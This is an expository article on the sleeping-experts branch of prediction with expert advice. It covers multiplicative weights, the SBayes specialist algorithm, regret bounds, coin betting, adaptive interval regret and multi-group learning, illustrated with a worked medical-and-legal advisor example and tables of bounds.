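# Sleeping experts and learning which advisor to trust in which domain

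## Advisors, weights and the problem of uneven competence

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in machine learning and game theory. A learner makes a long series of predictions, hears several advisors before each one, and uses their records to decide how much to trust each advisor. The theory goes back to James Hannan and Thomas Cover in the 1950s and 1960s. Its sleeping-experts branch deals with advisors that do not always give advice, either because they abstain or because the learner consults them only on some kinds of question. The learner judges each advisor only on the occasions when it gave advice.

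An advisor is any source of predictions or recommendations, such as a doctor, an AI model, or a rule as crude as "the same as yesterday". The usual technical term is "expert", which can mislead because the theory doesn't require an advisor to be any good.

### The game and its score

Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, explain the game with a rain forecast. Each morning a fixed group of forecasters state their probabilities of rain. The learner hears them and states its own. In the evening everyone, including the learner, takes a loss equal to the distance between their stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. A forecaster who said 0.7 on a dry day loses 0.7. If the forecasters answer only yes or no, each one's total loss is its number of errors.

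The theory makes no assumptions about the weather. Outcomes may follow a pattern, look random, or be chosen by an opponent who wants the learner to fail. A method can still guarantee low regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the advisor or rule used for comparison. It cannot guarantee a low total loss, because in the worst case nobody does better than guessing. The usual comparison is the single advisor who, in hindsight, was the best to follow throughout. A regret of 30 after 2,000 questions means the learner made 30 more errors than that advisor. If all the advisors are poor, the learner can have low regret and still be wrong most of the time.

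A learner who picks one advisor each round by a predictable rule cannot keep regret low. Orabona (2019) shows this in *Online Learning* with two advisors. An opponent who can foresee the choice gives a loss of 1 to the chosen advisor and 0 to the other, so after T rounds the learner has lost T, while the better advisor has lost at most T/2. The learner can avoid this by giving each advisor a weight and drawing one at random in proportion to the weights, provided the opponent has to fix the losses before the draw.

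*A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) presents the same idea without randomness. A gambler, tired of losing at the races, splits a fixed stake among friends according to how well each has been doing. The arithmetic is the same in both versions. An advisor's share of the total weight is its chance of deciding the next answer in the randomized version and its share of the stake in the gambler's, so it measures the advisor's influence.

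### Multiplicative weights

The standard way to set the weights is very simple. All advisors start equal. After each round the learner multiplies every advisor's weight by exp(−η × loss), where the loss is the one the advisor has just suffered and η, the learning rate, is a positive number that the learner chooses. An advisor with no loss keeps its weight, and one that erred sees it shrink. Because the factors multiply, the whole history collapses into one expression:

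weight of an advisor ∝ exp(−η × total loss of that advisor)

This is the multiplicative weights method, and Freund and Schapire's version is called Hedge. A common variant halves the weight of every advisor that errs, which corresponds to an η of about 0.69.

With a well-chosen η, and losses between 0 and 1, Orabona shows that the expected regret against the best of N advisors after T rounds is at most √(2T ln N). People usually quote this bound as "of order √(T ln N)". Since the square root of T grows more slowly than T, the average excess loss per round falls towards zero as T increases. The bound also grows slowly with the number of advisors, rising by a factor of only about 1.7 when N goes from 10 to 1,000. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found that when N and T are both large, the best achievable worst-case regret is √(T ln N / 2), which is still half of Orabona's bound. The guarantee holds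 for any set of advisors, which *Robust Online Learning* (2026) identifies as crucial when it applies the theorem.

The choice of η determines how strongly the learner favors advisors that have performed better. *From Many Models, One* (2025), on combining macroeconomic forecasts, notes that a large η concentrates the weight on the best advisor or advisors so far, while a small η leaves the weights nearly equal.

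### Three advisors and two subjects

Now suppose the questions come from two domains, with 1,000 medical questions and 1,000 legal ones. A domain, or context, is a set of questions that share a feature. Advisor A is good at medical questions and bad at legal ones. B is the reverse, though less extreme. C is mediocre at both. The learner ignores the subject of each question, keeps one weight per advisor, and uses η = 0.2.

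| Advisor | Medical errors (of 1,000) | Legal errors (of 1,000) | Total errors | Final share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (10%) | 400 (40%) | 500 | below 0.001% |
| B | 300 (30%) | 150 (15%) | 450 | about 12% |
| C | 220 (22%) | 220 (22%) | 440 | about 88% |

C ends with about 88% of the weight, although it isn't the best advisor in either domain. A ends with almost none, although it makes fewer than half as many medical errors as any other advisor.

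The ratio between two advisors' weights depends only on the gap between their total errors. B made 10 more errors than C over 2,000 questions, a difference of only half a percentage point in overall accuracy, yet its weight is exp(−0.2 × 10), or 0.135, times C's. A made 60 more errors than C, so its weight is exp(−12), or about six millionths, times C's. If error rates stay steady, the gap in errors grows in proportion to the number of questions, so the trailing advisor's weight shrinks exponentially relative to the leader's.

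The method does well compared with the best single advisor, C. Freund and Schapire's bound for a fixed learning rate is (η × best total + ln N) / (1 − exp(−η)), which with these numbers limits the learner's expected errors to about 492, against C's 440. But someone who followed A on medicine and B on law would have made only 250 errors, 190 fewer than C. Comparing the learner with the best single advisor leaves out this difference, because no single advisor did that well across both subjects.

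C's 88% share of the weight reflects the mix of questions at least as much as C's competence. If the error rates stay the same but the mix changes to 900 medical and 1,100 legal questions, B leads with 435 errors to C's 440 and takes about 73% of the weight. With 1,200 medical and 800 legal questions, A and C tie. C ranks first only when medicine supplies between roughly 47% and 60% of the questions. Any global ranking, meaning one order of advisors from best to worst used for every question, has this weakness when competence is uneven.

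The order of the questions also affects which advisor has influence along the way, though not the final weights, which depend only on totals. If all the medical questions come first, A finishes them 120 errors ahead of C and holds nearly all the weight. On law, A makes 18 more errors than C per hundred questions, so it takes about 667 legal questions to lose its lead. For most of that stretch, the learner follows the worst legal advisor of the three. Its expected total still ends up within ten errors of C's 440, so someone who looked only at its tiny regret would not notice the problem.

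### How many advisors really count

To say how concentrated influence is, it helps to have a single number. The effective number of advisors is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of influence:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)

Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared weights gives a number from 1, when one advisor has all the weight, to N, when N advisors have equal weights. In the example, 1 / (0.881² + 0.119²) is about 1.27, so the learner is in effect listening to little more than one advisor, though it hears three.

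Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera devised the measure in the late 1970s to describe how fragmented a political party system is. In the example from Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties*, a figure of 4.14 means that the system is as fragmented as if it had 4.14 parties of equal size. According to the same page, very different patterns can produce the same value, and a score of 3.00 may come from three parties or from twenty-three. This applies to advisors too, so one should look at the shares as well. The effective number of 1.27 is also too high if the learner takes a weighted vote instead of drawing an advisor at random, because C's 88% then outvotes the other two every time.

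In the short run, much of this comes from the choice of η = 0.2. Orabona's recommended rate for three advisors and 2,000 questions is √(2 ln 3 / 2,000), or about 0.033. It would leave C with 54% of the weight, B with 39% and A with 7%, an effective number of about 2.2. The lower rate only delays the concentration of weight, because the gap in errors grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the recommended η falls only with the square root of that number. After 200,000 questions at the same error rates, the recommended η is about 0.0033, C holds 96% of the weight, and the effective number is down to 1.07.

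Other methods also concentrate weight on the leading advisor. In *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, Calder and Drenska (2026) studied optimal play against an optimal opponent in the limit of a long game. They proved that when one advisor is far ahead, the optimal learner follows each trailing advisor with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the (suitably rescaled) gap widens. Concentrating trust is therefore right for a learner whose only aim is to match the best single advisor, so if the result looks wrong in the medical and legal example, the problem is that aim.

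### Advisors that abstain

The idea of letting advisors abstain came out of an attempt to predict the details of meetings. In *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms*, Blum (1997) compared two designs on data from a calendar program. In one, every advisor gives a prediction for every meeting. In the other, each advisor predicts only when a particular pair of conditions holds, for example that the event is a meeting and that graduate students will attend. Blum called these advisors specialists. In the same year, Freund, Schapire and colleagues developed the idea into a general framework in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, crediting it to an earlier conference version of Blum's paper. They described a specialist as awake when it makes a prediction and asleep otherwise, hence the name "sleeping experts", and called the conventional game, in which every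 advisor always predicts, "insomniac". The practical use they had in mind was sorting news articles by topic, with specialists that wake only when a certain word appears. They also pointed out that the usual comparison between the learner and a single advisor may not be possible here, since there may be no advisor who was awake the whole time.

An advisor who answers medical questions and declines legal ones is a specialist in this sense. One can also split an ordinary advisor into specialists, treating "A on medicine" and "A on law" as two advisors with separate records, so that A's legal errors no longer count against it on medical questions. That should prevent many errors, but its effect on influence is less clear. On medical questions, A makes 120 fewer errors than C, a far wider gap than the 10-error lead that gave C its 88% overall. Trust by domain may therefore spread influence among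 more advisors, or it may only move the concentration inside each domain.

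## How a specialist algorithm learns from advisors who abstain

When advisors can abstain, the learner needs a rule for setting the weight of an advisor who gave no advice, and a sensible benchmark for its own performance. Freund and colleagues worked out both, and much of the later work refines their solutions.

### The specialist game

Each round of the game has five steps. An opponent chooses which specialists are awake, and then what each of them predicts. The learner makes its own prediction, and the opponent chooses the outcome. The learner and the awake specialists then incur losses, while the sleeping specialists incur none. Letting the opponent choose who is awake is pessimistic, but it means that any guarantee proved in this game holds no matter why specialists speak or stay silent.

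The usual comparison with the best single advisor fails here because there may be no specialist who was awake in every round. Comparing total losses would also reward silence, since a specialist who never woke has a total loss of zero. Dividing each total by the number of rounds awake doesn't make the comparison fair, because a specialist who answered only easy questions and erred on 5% of them would rank above one who answered the hard questions and erred on 20%, even if nobody could have done better on the hard ones.

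Freund and colleagues compare the learner with a fixed mixture of specialists instead. The mixture has weights u, chosen in hindsight, that add up to 1. On each round, only the awake specialists' weights count, and they are rescaled to add up to 1. The mixture's loss can be measured as the weighted average of the specialists' losses or as the loss of their weighted average prediction. For most losses of interest, the second is at least as low, so it is the harder standard to meet.

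When a mixture puts all its weight on one specialist, the learner is compared with that specialist only on the rounds when the specialist was awake. The per-specialist regret is the learner's total loss on those rounds minus the specialist's. Most guarantees in this area bound this regret for every specialist at once.

### SBayes, line by line

The simplest algorithm in the 1997 paper is SBayes, a version of Bayes' rule for specialists. Forecasts are probabilities, and the loss is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. The specialists' weights p add up to 1 and usually start equal. On each round the learner does the following:

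1. It averages the probabilities x of the awake specialists in proportion to their weights. The result is its forecast, ŷ.
2. It observes whether the event happens.
3. It multiplies each awake specialist's weight by x/ŷ if the event happened, or by (1 − x)/(1 − ŷ) if it didn't.
4. It leaves the weight of every sleeping specialist alone.

Suppose that there are three specialists and the third is asleep. The forecast is (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6, and the event happens.

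| Specialist | Weight before | Probability given | Multiplied by | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.8/0.6 | 0.444 |
| Second | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.4/0.6 | 0.222 |
| Third | 0.333 | asleep | nothing | 0.333 |

A specialist gains weight exactly when its forecast was better than the learner's, because the multiplier compares the two. The learner's forecast is the weighted average of the awake specialists' forecasts, so the gains and losses cancel, and the awake pair's total weight stays at 0.667. If the learner instead shrank the weight of every specialist that suffered a loss, as in plain multiplicative weights, a specialist could gain influence by abstaining while the others made mistakes.

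Weights carry over even between specialists that have never been awake on the same question. If the first and third are awake on the next question, the first has 57% of the vote because it outperformed the second earlier.

### Why regret stays below ln N

The proof measures how far the learner's weights p are from the comparison mixture u. The measure is relative entropy:

RE(u‖p) = Σ uᵢ ln(uᵢ / pᵢ)

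It is zero when the two sets of weights agree and is never negative. Take a round on which the event happens. A sleeping specialist's weight doesn't change, so it contributes nothing to the change in relative entropy. An awake specialist's weight changes by the factor xᵢ/ŷ, so the relative entropy falls by

Σ uᵢ ln(xᵢ/ŷ), summed over the awake specialists.

But ln(xᵢ/ŷ) is just the learner's log loss minus specialist i's log loss. The same holds, with 1 − xᵢ and 1 − ŷ, when the event doesn't happen. So on every round

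fall in relative entropy = Σ uᵢ × (learner's loss − loss of specialist i), over the awake specialists.

Whenever the learner does worse than the mixture u, the distance between its weights and the mixture falls by the same amount. The total fall over all rounds cannot exceed the starting distance RE(u‖p₁), because the distance cannot go below zero.

Now put all of u on one specialist. With N specialists and equal starting weights, the starting distance is ln N, and therefore

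learner's loss − specialist's loss ≤ ln N, over the rounds on which the specialist was awake.

In the example, the learner lost 0.511 and the first specialist lost 0.223, so the learner's regret to that specialist was 0.288. This equals ln(0.444/0.333), the log of the specialist's new weight divided by its starting weight. In SBayes, a specialist's weight always equals its starting weight times exp(regret). No weight can exceed 1, so no regret can exceed ln N.

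The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds. With 1,000 specialists, the learner's total log loss over the rounds when a given specialist is awake exceeds that specialist's by at most 6.9, even after a million rounds. A difference of 6.9 is about the total log loss from ten forecasts of 50%.

A mixture can also describe specialists who take turns. If k of the N specialists cover all the rounds between them, with exactly one of the k awake each time, the learner's total loss exceeds theirs by at most k ln(N/k). Freund and colleagues show how this can reduce computation, using the example of predicting each bit in a string from the previous five. An ordinary learner would need about four billion advisors to compete with every possible lookup table. Sixty-four specialists can do the same job with the same guarantee. Each one wakes after a particular pattern of five bits and always makes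 the same prediction, so only two are awake at a time.

As in the ordinary game, the guarantee is only relative to the advisors available. If a specialist is always alone when it is awake, the learner repeats its forecast and the multiplier is always 1. The specialist then keeps its weight however bad its advice is, and the regret is zero. So a high weight in SBayes is evidence of skill only if the specialist gained it while other specialists were awake.

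The proof also takes the set of awake specialists as given. A medical specialist that abstains on every difficult case will have a good record on the remaining cases, and the bound holds on those. On the difficult cases, only the other specialists protect the learner. Whether real advisors abstain at the right times is an empirical question. If no specialist is awake, the learner needs a default prediction from another source.

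### Converting an ordinary algorithm

The argument also works for other losses, provided that each round's fall in relative entropy is at least a × (learner's loss) − b × (mixture's loss) for some positive constants a and b. For log loss, both constants are 1. Many ordinary algorithms have bounds that rest on such an inequality, and Freund and colleagues adapt all of these algorithms to specialists in the same way. The learner rescales the awake specialists' weights to add up to 1, then predicts and updates with the ordinary algorithm as if no other specialists existed. Afterwards, it rescales the new weights so that the awake group has the same combined weight as before the round. The ordinary algorithm's bound still holds, except that each round now counts in proportion to the mixture's weight on the awake specialists.

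For yes-or-no questions, where the learner may randomize, the constants are b = η and a = 2 ln(2/(1 + exp(−η))). In the medical and legal example with η = 0.2, a is about 0.190. Suppose the learner splits each of its three advisors into a medical and a legal specialist, making six. The specialist "A on medicine" makes 100 errors on the 1,000 medical questions, so the learner's expected number of errors on them is at most (0.2 × 100 + ln 6)/0.190, or about 115. The learner with a single weight per advisor ended up mostly following C, which made 220 errors on those questions.

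### Crediting a sleeper with the learner's own loss

Another way to reuse an ordinary algorithm, which requires no access to its proof, is to fill in each sleeping specialist's missing loss with the learner's own loss on that round. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, trace this trick to work by Alexey Chernov and Vladimir Vovk in 2009.

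In *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014) describe a method in which an ordinary algorithm keeps weights on all N specialists. In each round, the learner drops the sleeping specialists, rescales the remaining weights, predicts, and incurs a loss. It then gives the ordinary algorithm a loss for every specialist, using the true loss for those awake and the learner's own loss for those asleep. This avoids circularity because the prediction uses only the awake specialists, and the learner fills in the sleepers' losses afterwards.

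Assigning each sleeping specialist the average loss of the awake ones leaves the overall average unchanged. The ordinary algorithm's loss on this completed record therefore equals the learner's actual loss. In each round, its regret is zero against a sleeping specialist and equals the true regret against an awake one. Any bound on the ordinary algorithm's total regret therefore also bounds the learner's regret against each specialist over the rounds when that specialist is awake.

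In the worked example, one can treat the third specialist as if it had made the learner's own forecast of 0.6. The average of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 is still 0.6, and ordinary Bayes multiplies the third weight by 0.6/0.6, which leaves it unchanged. For log loss, this is the same as SBayes. With other losses, the two constructions can give slightly different weights.

### Bounds that grow with time awake

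With the credited record, the ordinary regret bound for N specialists over T rounds is of order √(T ln N), which grows with the total number of rounds. For 1,000 specialists and a million questions, this is about 2,600. That is no help against a specialist who was awake for only 1,000 rounds, because the learner cannot make more than 1,000 extra errors on those rounds anyway. A more useful bound would be of order √(awake rounds × ln N), counting only the rounds when that specialist was awake. The difference matters because rare specialists are often the reason for using this framework.

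A single learning rate doesn't suit every specialist. One that is seldom awake needs a high rate so that its weight adjusts in time, while one that is always awake needs a low rate so that runs of luck don't change its weight too much. According to Sun and colleagues, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour solved this problem in 2007 by giving each specialist its own rate, but the right setting depended on quantities known only at the end. One later application had to set aside half its data to estimate them. Sun and colleagues simplified a method of Gaillard and colleagues, letting each specialist's rate fall roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds it has been awake so far. This adds only a term of order ln ln T inside the square root in the regret bound, and ln ln T is about 2.6 for a million rounds.

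Gaillard and colleagues had already gone further with what they call a second-order bound. Regret against specialist k is of order

√(ln N × Σ (learner's loss − loss of k)²)

up to a small factor in ln ln T. The sum is over squared differences between the two losses, and on a credited record these differences are zero whenever k is asleep. The bound is therefore never worse than order √(awake rounds × ln N), and it is much better when the learner and the specialist perform almost alike. Older refinements don't survive the crediting step. For instance, there are ordinary bounds that are small when the advisor's own total loss is small, but on a credited record that total includes everything the learner lost while the specialist slept.

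Their algorithm multiplies the weight of each awake specialist k by 1 + ηₖ × (learner's loss − loss of k), where ηₖ is k's learning rate, and then gives specialists influence in proportion to weight times learning rate. Sun and colleagues provide explicit constants for a slightly improved version. For example, if one of 1,000 specialists is awake for 10,000 of a million rounds and its loss is always within 0.1 of the learner's, the squared differences add up to at most 100, and the constants give a regret of at most about 170. The bound that only counts awake rounds gives about 1,500.

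The improvement reinforces itself when one advisor is clearly best. As the learner puts more weight on that advisor, their losses become more alike and the bound grows more slowly. For the case where every advisor is always awake, Gaillard and colleagues prove that if each round is an independent draw and the best advisor leads every other by at least α on average, expected regret stays of order (ln N)/α however many rounds are played.

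The same paper allows a specialist to be partly awake. The specialist states a confidence between 0 and 1, which scales how much the round counts. If a specialist cuts all its confidences to a tenth of their original values, the main term of the bound also falls to a tenth, compared with about a third under the best earlier bound.

The second-order bound seems to have had no specific application for twelve years. Sun and colleagues offer what may be the first, which is learning one prediction rule that has to do well on many overlapping groups of cases. On a group with n observations, the gap between the rule's error and that of the group's best predictor normally shrinks like 1/√n. With the second-order bound it shrinks like 1/n if the same predictor is clearly best in every part of the group. They give a counterexample showing that a clear lead on average over the whole group is not enough.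 The learner doesn't need to know beforehand which groups meet this condition.

### Betting on each specialist

*Improved Strongly Adaptive Online Learning using Coin Betting* (Jun, Orabona and colleagues, 2017) gives an algorithm that needs no learning rate. It assigns each specialist an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit of money and bets on the specialist to beat the learner whenever the specialist is awake. The payoff depends on the difference between the learner's loss and the specialist's. The gambler stakes a fraction of current wealth equal to the specialist's total lead over the learner so far, divided by one more than the number of rounds the specialist has been awake. For example, a lead of 20 after 99 awake rounds means a stake of 20% of current wealth. The learner then weights the awake specialists in proportion to their gamblers' stakes. A specialist that is behind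 the learner gets no weight until it recovers. If no awake specialist has a positive stake, the learner uses the starting weights.

The learner's loss is a weighted average of the specialists' losses, with the stakes as weights, and it follows that the gamblers as a group can never make a profit. They start with N units between them, so no single gambler can ever have more than N. But a gambler whose specialist leads by R over S awake rounds must have wealth of roughly exp(R²/2S) or more, leaving aside a smaller factor. The lead R, which is the regret, therefore has to stay below

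√(2S × (ln N + ½ ln T + 2))

This kind of argument turns a guarantee about a gambler's wealth into a guarantee about a learner's regret. In his 2026 foreword to Orabona's textbook, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi describes it as one of the book's most striking contributions.

Order-of-growth statements omit constants, so the table gives the largest regret that each published bound allows with 1,000 specialists and a million rounds. "No limit" means that the bound exceeds the number of awake rounds, so it rules nothing out.

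| Rounds awake | Credited losses, one shared rate | Separate rates | Coin betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no limit | no limit | 56 |
| 1,000 | no limit | 476 | 178 |
| 10,000 | 3,717 | 1,501 | 562 |
| 100,000 | 3,717 | 4,740 | 1,778 |

Coin betting has the best figures here, although its bound contains ln T where the separate-rates bound has only ln ln T. For a specialist awake 100,000 times, the constants make the separate-rates bound worse than the plain one. These figures are proven worst cases, and the actual regret of any of the methods may be far smaller. But even under the best bound, the learner may make 56 extra errors over a specialist's first 100 questions, so the bounds guarantee little for an advisor who has spoken only a few times.

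### Advisors whose competence changes

A specialist's domain can be a stretch of time as well as a subject. Freund and colleagues create a specialist for every advisor and every pair of start and end dates. Each specialist repeats its advisor's forecasts between those dates and sleeps otherwise. An advisor who improves, or a model that someone updates, therefore has specialists whose records begin after the change.

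There are infinitely many such specialists, so they cannot all start with equal weights. Freund and colleagues give less starting weight to specialists with later end dates, so that the weights add up to 1. The regret against any specialist is at most ln(1/starting weight). Suppose the three advisors in the medical and legal example state probabilities, and all 1,000 medical questions come first. The specialist "B from question 1,001 to question 2,000" has a starting weight that limits regret to about 22 units of log loss, or 0.022 per legal question. The learner with one weight per advisor, by contrast, was slow to stop following A. Even with infinitely many specialists, the learner needs little computation, because it can store the combined weight of each advisor's awake specialists as a single number and update that number directly.

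That shortcut is for log loss. For general losses, later methods use a smaller set of intervals, with lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each length tiling the timeline. Only 20 of these intervals contain the millionth round. Any other stretch can be split into them, as rounds 3 to 12 split into 3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12. A fresh copy of an ordinary learning algorithm runs on each interval, and a specialist algorithm combines the copies that are awake. Jun and colleagues combine them with coin betting and obtain regret of order √(length × ln(NT)) on every stretch of time simultaneously. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) uses the same kind of intervals for probability forecasts, and combines the copies using the crediting method and second-order bound of Gaillard and colleagues.

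A learner with low regret on every stretch also has low regret when the best advisor changes from time to time. If the best advisor changes m times, the changes divide the timeline into m + 1 stretches, and adding up their regrets gives a total of order √((m + 1) × T × ln(NT)). The learner doesn't need to know m or when the changes happen. The constants are again large. Over a million rounds, the bound of Jun and colleagues guarantees nothing for stretches shorter than about 6,500 rounds, even before adding the regret of the copies.

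In practice adaptation can be much faster. Jun and colleagues ran 600 rounds with 1,000 advisors whose losses were random numbers between 0 and 1. In each third of the run, they lowered the losses of a different advisor by up to a half. Averaged over 50 repetitions, their method adapted to each change sooner than its rivals and had the lowest loss after it had adapted. Fixed Share, an older method, adapted most slowly even though it was given the number of changes and the length of the run, but it did about as well afterwards and needs less computation. This is modest evidence, because the data were artificial, with abrupt changes and a large gap between the best advisor and the rest, and the researchers were testing their own method. They also used a somewhat different set of intervals from the one in their main proof, because it worked better.

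A common alternative to guaranteeing low regret on every interval is to discount old losses, so that a loss from k rounds ago counts λᵏ times as much as a current one. With λ = 0.99, the learner in effect looks back about 100 rounds. But λ is hard to choose without knowing how fast the advisors change. Yang, Yang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* that a learner with low regret on every interval also has low discounted regret for all values of λ at once. This is because discounted regret against a fixed competitor is a weighted average of the ordinary regrets over the last round, the last two rounds, the last three, and so on, and the interval guarantee limits each of these.

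Low regret on every interval does not, in general, guarantee good tracking of a competitor that moves gradually. Many people had expected that it would, and in June, *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret* (2026) still described the general relationship between the two goals as unclear. In September, Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, constructed decisions inside a ball that have the best possible regret on every interval but track a moving target much worse than the best methods do. The result depends on the shape of the set of possible decisions. When the decision is how to divide weight among a fixed list of advisors, the set has flat faces and corners, and low regret on every interval does imply good tracking, as Haipeng Luo and Robert Schapire showed in 2015. The counterexample therefore doesn't affect the use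 of interval specialists for expert advice.

All of this assumes that the learner can shift its trust freely. In many organizations, changing advisors costs money or causes disruption. Weights also have to change when specialists wake or fall asleep, even if nobody's record has changed. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (Jacobsen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for every change in the weights, called a movement cost, whose size may vary from round to round. Its bound is second-order, like that of Gaillard and colleagues, with an extra term for the size of the penalty while the specialist was awake. Without the penalty, one can recover the bound of Jun and colleagues from it. The paper also treats delayed feedback as a kind of movement cost, and finds that regret over an interval then grows with the square root of its length plus the total delay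 within it.

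## Choosing the contexts and the standard of comparison

The specialist guarantees hold regardless of when each advisor gives advice or abstains. Most real advisors, though, answer whatever they are asked, so the learner usually has to define the domains itself. It also has to choose a standard to measure its performance against, because picking the best advisor in each domain and following the best overall ranking of advisors can select different advisors.

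### One specialist for each advisor and context

We start with a list F of advisors and a list G of contexts. The contexts may overlap, since a question about a surgeon's liability is both medical and legal. Each pair (f, g) of an advisor and a context becomes a specialist, like "A on medicine" earlier, and is awake when the question lies in g. Ten advisors and 50 contexts make 500 specialists. A question that lies in three contexts wakes 30 of them, and each advisor's influence on the answer is the combined share of its three pairs.

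*Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (Blum and Lykouris, 2019) applies this construction to decisions about people, such as whom to admit to an honors class. Its contexts are overlapping population groups, and a rule counts as unfair to a group if another available rule does significantly better on that group's members. A specialist algorithm keeps regret low on every group at once, and adding one context that contains everybody gives the usual overall guarantee too. If someone later proposes a new rule for a group, the learner can add it as a specialist that has been asleep until then.

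In *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, Tosh and Hsu (2021) adapted the idea to a fixed set of n recorded questions drawn independently from one source. In multi-group learning, the goal is a single prediction rule that does nearly as well on every context as that context's best advisor. Their work was partly motivated by the danger that a diagnostic model could be accurate overall but concentrate its errors on a rare, aggressive kind of lung cancer. Their learner works through the records with a specialist algorithm and keeps the weights from every stage. For each new question, it picks one of the n stages at random and uses its weights.

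Write P(g) for the fraction of questions in context g, and |F| and |G| for the numbers of advisors and contexts. The error term then follows in three steps:

1. About nP(g) questions fall in g, and there are |F||G| specialists. The regret on g against any advisor is therefore of order √(nP(g) × log(|F||G|)).
2. Dividing by nP(g) gives the average excess loss per question, √(log(|F||G|) / (nP(g))).
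3. The learner fixed each stage's weights before it saw the next question, so each question was a fair test of them. Luck in these tests adds an error of order √(log|G| / (nP(g))), which is no larger than the term in step 2.

With 10 advisors, 50 contexts and 10,000 questions, log(|F||G|) is about 6.2. Leaving out constants, the error term is roughly 0.25 for a context holding 1% of the questions and 0.035 for one holding half. The learner's guarantee on the small context is therefore weak, because it allows an excess of about 25 percentage points.

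These figures show how the error scales, but the proven bounds are far looser. With Tosh and Hsu's constants and a 5% chance of failure, the bound rules nothing out until a context has more than 70,000 questions.

### The price of fine contexts

The number of contexts appears only inside the logarithm, so adding contexts increases the error term slowly. With 5,000 contexts instead of 50, the 0.25 rises to about 0.33. Making contexts smaller has a larger effect. Dividing a context into ten equal parts multiplies the error term on each part by √10, or about 3.2. The learner can use broad and narrow contexts together, keeping pairs for both "medicine" and "pediatric cardiology", and the guarantee covers both.

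Sun and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the logarithm in general. In their construction, every question has m yes-or-no features, and each value of each feature defines a context, giving 2m contexts. The right answer depends slightly on one feature, and the learner doesn't know which. When m is large, some irrelevant features will look predictive by chance. For every learner, there is a case where, with probability at least a quarter, the learner's error on some context exceeds the best advisor's by at least (1/64) × √(log(2|G|) / (nP(g))).

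A simpler plan is to group questions that belong to exactly the same contexts into cells and choose the best advisor in each cell. If the contexts don't overlap, the cells are the same as the contexts and nothing is lost. But 50 overlapping contexts can produce 2⁵⁰ cells, about a thousand trillion, and nearly all would be empty.

Keeping a separate record for each cell can work badly even when there are few cells. Suppose there are 50 types of question with 200 recorded questions each, and two advisors who always give opposite answers. The first is right 52% of the time on every type. A learner who keeps a separate record for each type will prefer the wrong advisor on about 29% of the types, because 200 questions are too few to show such a small difference reliably. If each context instead consists of all the types but one, its record covers 9,800 questions, and the worse advisor will almost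 never come out ahead. Sun and colleagues use contexts of this shape to prove that the error of the cell method can grow with √|G|, where |G| is the number of contexts, while the error of the pairs grows only with √(log|G|). For 50 contexts, these factors are 7.1 and 2.0.

For very large families of contexts, such as every group that a small decision tree can describe, even one weight per pair of context and advisor is too many. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, measures the richness of a family by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can divide in every possible way. Let d_G and d_H be the VC dimensions of the contexts and the advisors. Under mild conditions on the two families, a learner needs on the order of (d_G + d_H)/ε² examples to bring the excess error on every context, weighted by that context's share of the questions,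 below ε. It needs this many even with unlimited computing power.

Okoroafor also gives a method that needs no more examples than this, up to logarithmic factors. Instead of listing the pairs, it repeatedly calls a routine that searches for the best combination of advisor and context. This search can be NP-hard even when the advisors and the contexts are each easy to search separately. If each question lies in at most k contexts and the learner can list those contexts, as in a subject tree with k levels, the method has to search only the advisors, and log k replaces the dimension of the contexts, however many contexts there are.

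### When the error shrinks faster

If every context has an advisor who never errs on it, the learning problem becomes much easier. Tosh and Hsu's method for this case picks an advisor with no recorded errors for each context, and answers a new question by majority vote among the advisors picked for the contexts it lies in. The error is then of order log(|F||G|) / (nP(g)), without the square root. The method can fail when some contexts lack a perfect advisor. Tosh and Hsu construct such a case with two advisors and three contexts, where every possible version of the vote is more than 25 percentage points worse on some context than the best advisor for that context.

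They also describe an easier-to-read rule called a decision list. The learner starts with the best overall advisor. It then looks for a context on which some advisor beats the current list by more than a set tolerance, and puts that advisor-context pair at the top. It repeats this until no such pair remains. To answer a question, it reads down the list and follows the advisor in the first pair whose context contains the question. This simpler rule has a weaker guarantee, as the table shows for the same 10 advisors, 50 contexts and 10,000 questions. The table again omits constants, and it assumes the smallest context holds 1% of the questions.

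| Share of questions | Questions in context | Specialist pairs | Decision list | Perfect advisor in every context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.25 | no limit | 0.062 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.079 | 0.85 | 0.0062 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.035 | 0.50 | 0.0012 |

A decision list ranks advisor-context pairs. Tosh and Hsu prove that knowing the size of each context and each advisor's loss on it is not always enough to choose a good list, because these figures don't show which advisor is better where contexts overlap. They describe two populations with identical figures, yet any single list is at least 12.5 percentage points worse than the best advisor on some context in one of the two.

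Perfect advisors are rare, but Sun and colleagues found a weaker condition that still gives the fast rate. Write L for log(|F||G|) and R for the regret on a context. By the second-order bound, R is at most of order √(L × the sum of squared loss differences). Suppose that, for every way of weighting the awake pairs, the average squared difference is at most γ times the average difference. Then the sum of squared differences is at most about γR, so R is at most of order √(LγR), and therefore at most of order γL. Dividing by nP(g) gives an error of at most order γL / (nP(g)).

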